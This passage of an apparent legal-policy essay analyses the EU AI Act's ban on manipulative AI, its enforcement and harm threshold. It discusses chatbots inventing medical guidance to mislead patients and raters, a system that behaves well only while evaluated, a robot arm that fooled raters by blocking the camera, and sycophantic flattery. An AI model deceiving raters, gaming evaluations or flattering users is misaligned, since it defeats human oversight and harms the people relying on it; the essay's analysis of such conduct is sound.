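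Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI tailors it to a customer's tastes. Under the guidelines, however, it is objectionable for a system to secretly read customers' emotions and offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Many products fall between these clear cases. For example, a shopping assistant may disclose that it earns commission and still choose its words by predicting what will make each customer buy.

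The guidelines also suggest that labelling chatbots as AI reduces the risk of deception. But such a label made almost no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so a company that relies on labelling alone has probably done little to prevent manipulation.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Wider enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor share the work. Companies must now tell people when they are talking to an AI. A company that breaches the manipulation ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

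No public decision under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is unclear how strictly authorities will apply its conditions. Since 2 December, it has also been illegal to supply or use AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. This newer ban looks much easier to enforce, because an authority can look at the image and check for consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) does not require proof of a distorted decision or significant harm.

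### The same answer, given to a patient and to a rater

Suppose someone with a transplanted kidney wants to stop taking anti-rejection medicine for a week because it causes nausea. A chatbot replies that this is safe and cites a hospital guideline it made up. Now suppose that, before release, the same model gave the same answer to a paid rater, who approved it.

| Condition | Patient | Rater |
|---|---|---|
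| System on the market or in use | Yes | Usually not yet |
| Deceptive technique | Probably | Probably |
| Distorted decision | Stops the medicine | Approves a wrong answer |
| Significant harm | Could lose the kidney | Little or none to the rater |

The ban could well cover the patient's case. The company's best defence would be that the chatbot invented the guideline incidentally, as all chatbots sometimes do. That defence is weakest in sensitive areas such as health, and it would be weaker still if matched prompts showed that the chatbot invented guidelines mainly for patients who wanted permission to stop.

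The rater's case faces obstacles because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. The European Commission says developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tests versions on customers could not rely on it. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when paid raters judge a chatbot already on sale and the company uses their ratings to train the next version.

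Even without the exclusion, the authority would have to prove significant harm. The rater loses at most a small bonus. Harm to other people also counts, and the rating might help train a model that later endangers patients, but the authority would need to show a plausible link between that harm and the rater's decision. Because each model is trained on thousands of ratings, the authority would find it much simpler to wait for the release and examine what the chatbot tells patients.

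The guidelines discuss one similar case, a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends. They treat this as a deceptive technique that is dangerous because it defeats human oversight, but the ban still applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely. An invented guideline that fools a rater could meet that condition. A minor mistake, such as the false explanation of why 0.1 and 0.2 do not add up to exactly 0.3, might never cause any harm, in which case the ban would not apply.

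Under the Market Abuse Regulation, someone who knowingly supplies false data for a financial benchmark commits manipulation, even if no authority can identify anyone who suffered significant harm. The AI Act's ban does not protect ratings of AI outputs in this way, although developers may rely on them to decide whether a model is safe to release. A separate duty might partly make up for this, since Xinhua reports that companies with the most advanced models must take measures against the risk of harmful manipulation. There are still good reasons to exempt testing from a ban, since Wen and colleagues had to let a model mislead raters to find out that it could, and a ban would discourage such research.

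### Vague terms and a high threshold

Before the Act became law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) complained in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a draft left its central terms undefined, including "manipulative", "deceptive" and "informed decision". The final Act still does not define the techniques, but the guidelines fill some of the gaps. For example, they apply "subliminal" to influence when a person is unaware of how it works or what effects it has, which is close to a broad definition Franklin and colleagues recommended.

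Franklin and colleagues propose that a decision is informed only if, among other things, nobody has manipulated the person making it. Under that definition, any successful manipulation would automatically impair an informed decision, so the part of the ban that requires such impairment would add nothing. The CFTC's argument about DRW was circular in a similar way.

Their proposed definition of deception would also exclude one of their own examples. A simulated robot arm, trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to succeed. Raters therefore approved failed attempts. The definition requires an aim to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, and a failed grasp in a simulation was unlikely to cause any.

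A more persuasive criticism is that the ban focuses on behaviour and neglects preferences. A chatbot might spend months making gambling seem glamorous to someone who places a first bet a year later, when it would be hard to connect the bet to any particular conversation. The guidelines help by referring to effects on opinions and beliefs, but an authority must still link those effects to a harmful decision.

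The harm threshold excludes many other cases. Suppose a chatbot invents trial results and persuades a million people to spend €5 each on a useless supplement. Together they lose €5 million, but under the guidelines the effect on each individual must be significant, so the ban probably would not apply. Most of the flattery in the GPT-4o incident would fall outside the ban for the same reason.

If the rules dropped the list of techniques and judged a system only by its effects, a company would be liable whenever its system changed someone's decision and harm followed. This would avoid arguments about what counts as manipulative, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary advertising and honest advice. A financial chatbot might accurately explain the risks of a share to a customer who then buys it and loses money. A medical chatbot might recommend an operation that usually succeeds but leaves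 one patient worse off. Companies whose systems change the most minds would also face the most liability, and in the largest persuasion study the most effective strategy was to offer plenty of facts.

That is a strong argument for keeping some requirement of deception or manipulation, but a weaker one for keeping the harm threshold so high. As the European Commission acknowledges, EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, yet it still allows ordinary advertising because it bans only unfair practices, such as misleading or aggressive ones. The people who bought the useless supplement might therefore have a remedy under consumer law, but the rater probably would not, because that law protects buyers and a rater is doing a job.
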